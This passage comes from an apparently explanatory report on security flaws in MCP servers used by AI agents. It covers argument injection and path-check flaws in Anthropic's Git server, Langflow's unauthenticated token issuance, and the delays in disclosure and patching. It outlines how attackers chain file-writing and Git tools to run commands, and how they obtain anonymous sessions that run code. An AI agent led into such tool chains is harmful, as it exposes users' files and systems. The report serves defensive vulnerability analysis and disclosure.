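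The researchers then looked for attacks that could do more direct harm. On 6 July they sent a second report, which added the argument injection in `git_diff` and the attack that ran commands with the help of a file-writing tool. Anthropic reopened the case on 24 July and accepted it on 10 September.

Cyata gives no reason for the first decision. The flaws reported in June let an attacker bring private files into the model's context, but not send them out or run a program. Companies often want proof of harm because they receive many reports of flaws with no practical effect. But the `--repository` option was supposed to confine the server to one repository and didn't. That was a defect even without a known way to exploit it, and GitHub later gave it its own CVE number. If the researchers had stopped after the first reply, the `git_diff` flaw might also have stayed in the server.

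Cyata's timeline gives 17 December as the date of both the three CVE numbers and the fix. The release history is more complicated:

| Flaw | Repair | First repaired release | CVE record published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted `git_init` | Tool removed | 2025.9.25, on 25 September | 17 December |
| Argument injection in `git_diff` and `git_checkout` | Check added | 2025.12.18, on 18 December | 17 December |
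| Missing path check | Check added | 2025.12.18, on 18 December | 17 December |

The maintainers had already removed `git_init` in version 2025.9.25, according to *mcp-server-git's unrestricted git_init tool allows repository creation at arbitrary filesystem locations* (2025) by MITRE, the non-profit that maintains the official CVE records. Piwheels, a site that builds Python packages for Raspberry Pi computers, dates that version to 25 September in the release list on its *mcp-server-git* page. That was 15 days after Anthropic accepted the report. Users who kept the server up to date therefore lost the dangerous tool 83 days before the reason was published in a public record.

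The records for the other two flaws named a fixed version that was apparently never released. MITRE's *mcp-server-git has missing path validation when using --repository flag* (2025) advises users to install 2025.12.17 "upon release", but piwheels lists no such version. The next release was 2025.12.18, and GitLab's entry on the argument injection, updated on 20 December, gives that as the fixed version. A scanner that used the original number would still have classified every listed release correctly, because piwheels lists none between 2025.11.25 and 2025.12.18.

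The 176 days therefore run from the first report to the last code change. Users could install the first repair after 93 days and the path check after 177. The argument check came out in the same release as the path check, 165 days after the researchers reported the flaw it fixes.

When a repair is published long before its CVE record, attackers can learn of the flaw before some users know to update. The Git server's code is public, so an attacker who compared two versions could have noticed that `git_init` was gone and worked out why. A company that updates only when a CVE alert arrives would have had no alert until December. There is no sign that anyone took advantage of this delay. On 18 December the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation of either path flaw, according to MITRE, but judged that an attacker could automate both attacks.

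### Adding a check, removing a tool or changing the protocol

Patching a flaw by adding a check on a tool's arguments keeps the feature working. The web shop's developer can still compare two versions of the project with `git_diff`, and the server refuses only values that look like options or don't name a real version. But a check protects only the arguments it covers, as the later flaw in `git_add` showed.

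Removing a tool prevents attackers from exploiting its arguments, but it also takes the feature away from legitimate users. For `git_init` this was a small loss, because developers can create a repository with a single terminal command.

It is less clear whether removing `git_init` also blocked the attack that uses a file-writing tool. Cyata's attack needed `git_init` only to create a repository, and the web shop's project is already a repository. The new path check may not help either, because it allows calls to the configured repository, which the attacker would use.

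The removal prevents the Git server from turning an arbitrary directory into a repository, but Cyata does not report repeating the attack on an existing repository with the repaired server. That variant may work in one editor and fail in another because some ways of writing files are now more restricted.

Cyata also suggests watching for unexpected `.git` directories, where Git keeps a repository's settings and history. That would reveal the original attack but not the variant, because the web shop's project already has a `.git` directory. A developer can prevent the variant by denying every file-writing tool access to `.git`, if the tool or a sandbox can enforce that.

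A protocol change can remove a weakness from many products at once. The July 2026 revision did this by dropping sessions. It also began phasing out sampling, which lets servers query the host's model. Jaiswal (2026) explains in *MCP 2026-07-28* that sampling complicated the trust boundaries between client and server. Servers that need a model are supposed to contact a provider directly instead.

The Git server ignored `--repository` because of its own code, so revising the protocol could not have fixed it. A protocol change makes sense when correct implementations share a weakness, but it takes far longer to reach users than a few new lines of code in one server.

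### An incomplete repair in Langflow

A repair can reduce the harm from a flaw without removing it, as happened with Langflow, the program for building AI agents that gave a session token to visitors without an account. In July 2026, IBM, which handles Langflow's vulnerability reports, warned in *Unauthenticated Superuser Token Issuance via Auto-Login Endpoint* (2026) that anyone who could reach a Langflow server over a network could obtain an administrator's token, valid for 365 days, without a password. The cause was an automatic login feature that was on by default. Loose rules about which websites could contact the server might also have let a malicious page steal a token through a visitor's browser. IBM scored the flaw 9.8 out of 10 and told users to install version 1.10.1.

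On 28 October IBM published another bulletin, with two more flaws that scored 9.8. IBM described one as "an incomplete remediation of an auto-login security control", according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026). The flaws affected every release from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8, including the one IBM had recommended in July.

Trent (2026), in *MCP as the New Attack Surface*, explains that the earlier fixes shortened the life of the tokens, but the server still issued sessions to anonymous callers. A shorter life limits what a thief can do with a stolen token but does little against an attacker who can request a new one whenever the old one expires. Trent's account fits the July bulletin, in which IBM described both the tokens' long life and the lack of any authentication as faults.

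According to Trent, an attacker with such a session could list Langflow's tools over MCP, create a workflow containing Python code and have the server run it. A public module for Metasploit, a collection of attack programs that security testers use, already connects to a Langflow server without credentials and lists the tools, but it does not run code. The Hacker News reports that neither critical flaw was in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities at the end of October, although six other Langflow flaws were.

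Version 1.13.0 turns automatic login off by default. Turning it off on an older version may not be enough, because the October bulletin does not make clear whether servers where it was already off were safe, and IBM offered no workaround for operators who could not upgrade.

IBM's *Langflow is affected by multiple authentication bypass, path traversal, authorization* describes a similar flaw in another part of Langflow, a function that decided which MCP connections needed a key. The function didn't handle the default setting, `none`, so when the optional MCP Composer component was enabled, the server treated callers without credentials as the system's superuser. IBM attributed this flaw, too, to an incomplete earlier repair.

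In both cases, the developers could have caught the mistake with a simple test that sends a request without credentials under the default settings and checks that the server refuses it. A test of the token's expiry date would have passed even though the server accepted unauthenticated requests.

### Who accepts a report about a combination

When a flaw depends on several tools, a researcher may have trouble finding anyone to accept the report. *Agent Smith in Action* describes one such case, in which the developers of a browser-automation server first ruled the report out of scope, then fixed the upload tool about two weeks later. The paper doesn't name the server or establish that the report prompted the fix.

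The developers' first answer is understandable, because the harm came from the order of the calls. But all the tools belonged to one project, so its developers could break the sequence themselves once they decided to. If the tools had come from different servers, each developer could have correctly given the same answer about their own product.

Cyata could argue for a fix more easily, even though its attack crossed two products, because one step depended on a Git server tool that ignored any limit on where it worked, and the server's maintainers were plainly responsible for that tool. The variant with an existing repository has no such step. The file server could refuse to write Git settings, the Git server could ignore filters, and the host could warn about using the two servers together, but none of their developers has an obvious duty to act first. A researcher who finds this kind of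 flaw will probably do better by proposing one specific change to one developer than by sending everyone a description of the whole attack.

A project can fix a flaw without accepting it as a vulnerability. It may then not publish an advisory or request a CVE number, so users of the old version have no particular reason to update.

The MCP project's security policy warns that the STDIO transport is not a sandbox. If a report shows only that a client runs the command in its configuration, the maintainers will therefore probably call this intended behaviour, as Anthropic did when OX Security reported it. A report has a better chance of being accepted if it shows that the code breaks a limit the software is supposed to enforce, as the Git server did with `--repository`. Even then, acceptance isn't certain, as Anthropic's first reply to Cyata showed.

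### Why a released patch may not reach users

When a company copies an open-source server and changes it, a fix to the original reaches the copy only if someone applies it there. JPMorgan's copy of an Amazon server had a flaw that the original did not, so advisories for the original would not have covered it.

Developers also make the same mistake in independently written code, and then each owner must be told and respond separately. Stanciuc reports that Mohiuddin, who found the JPMorgan flaw, says five US federal MCP servers still had open findings in October 2026. One of them handles claims for the Department of Veterans Affairs.

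A configuration entry that specifies a version keeps that version in use, including its flaws, until somebody edits the entry. In May 2026, piwheels still listed all 13 releases of the Git server that came before the December fixes. An entry without a version number may also run an old release, because `uvx` can reuse a copy it downloaded earlier.

Trent still recommends pinning exact versions and, for containers, a fingerprint that fixes the image's entire contents. The fingerprint delays fixes to every package inside the container, so it works best with an inventory, which Trent also recommends. To build one, a company collects the MCP configuration files from its machines and records each server's name, version and connection type. It can then quickly find vulnerable copies when an advisory appears.

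Even an operator who updates promptly can choose the wrong release. Langflow's developers released versions 1.12.8 and 1.13.0 on 22 October, but only 1.13.0 contained the fixes. Operators who updated to 1.12.8 still had a vulnerable server, though staying within the 1.12 series would normally be the cautious choice because it is less likely to break anything. IBM published its bulletin six days later.

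Upgrading Langflow safely also takes work. According to The Hacker News, operators must first back up the database, the secret key and uploaded files, and those who relied on automatic login must prepare the existing account for a password. Operators who don't prepare the account may be unable to sign in, and reinstalling Langflow to regain access can permanently delete their workflows. Operators whose server appears to work may well put off the upgrade.

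*Abandoned servers* get no patches. A researcher can report a flaw in one, but there may be no maintainer left to respond. The server can remain in a catalogue or a user's configuration file for years, and users can't easily tell whether a project without updates is finished or neglected. The remedy is to replace the server or run it in a sandbox.

Changes to the protocol take the longest to arrive. Under the policy Jaiswal describes, a deprecated feature keeps working for at least 12 months, so features deprecated in the July 2026 revision can be removed on 28 July 2027 at the earliest. Jaiswal was writing about the release candidate, a week before the final text, and the features proposed for deprecation included sampling, Roots and dynamic client registration, the feature behind the confused deputy attack on proxy servers. The delay helps developers, who previously had no formal assurance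 that a feature would not disappear without warning. But it also means an attack on a deprecated feature can keep working against users for a year or more, unless their host or server turns the feature off sooner.

Cyata's timeline and IBM's bulletins give the dates of reports and repaired releases, but not the share of installations running those releases, which would show how much these obstacles matter. Download counts are a poor substitute, partly because a copy frozen at one version may never contact the download site again.

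Maintainers' delays are known only for individual cases. They range from about two weeks for the browser server to 177 days for the Git server's missing path check. Langflow's developers released the version that turned automatic login off 112 days after IBM's July bulletin. These cases don't show the typical delay, because researchers and journalists are more likely to write about a flaw once it has a fix. *Agent Smith in Action* reported its confirmed findings to maintainers and server catalogues, and a follow-up on those reports would give a much better estimate than the published cases.
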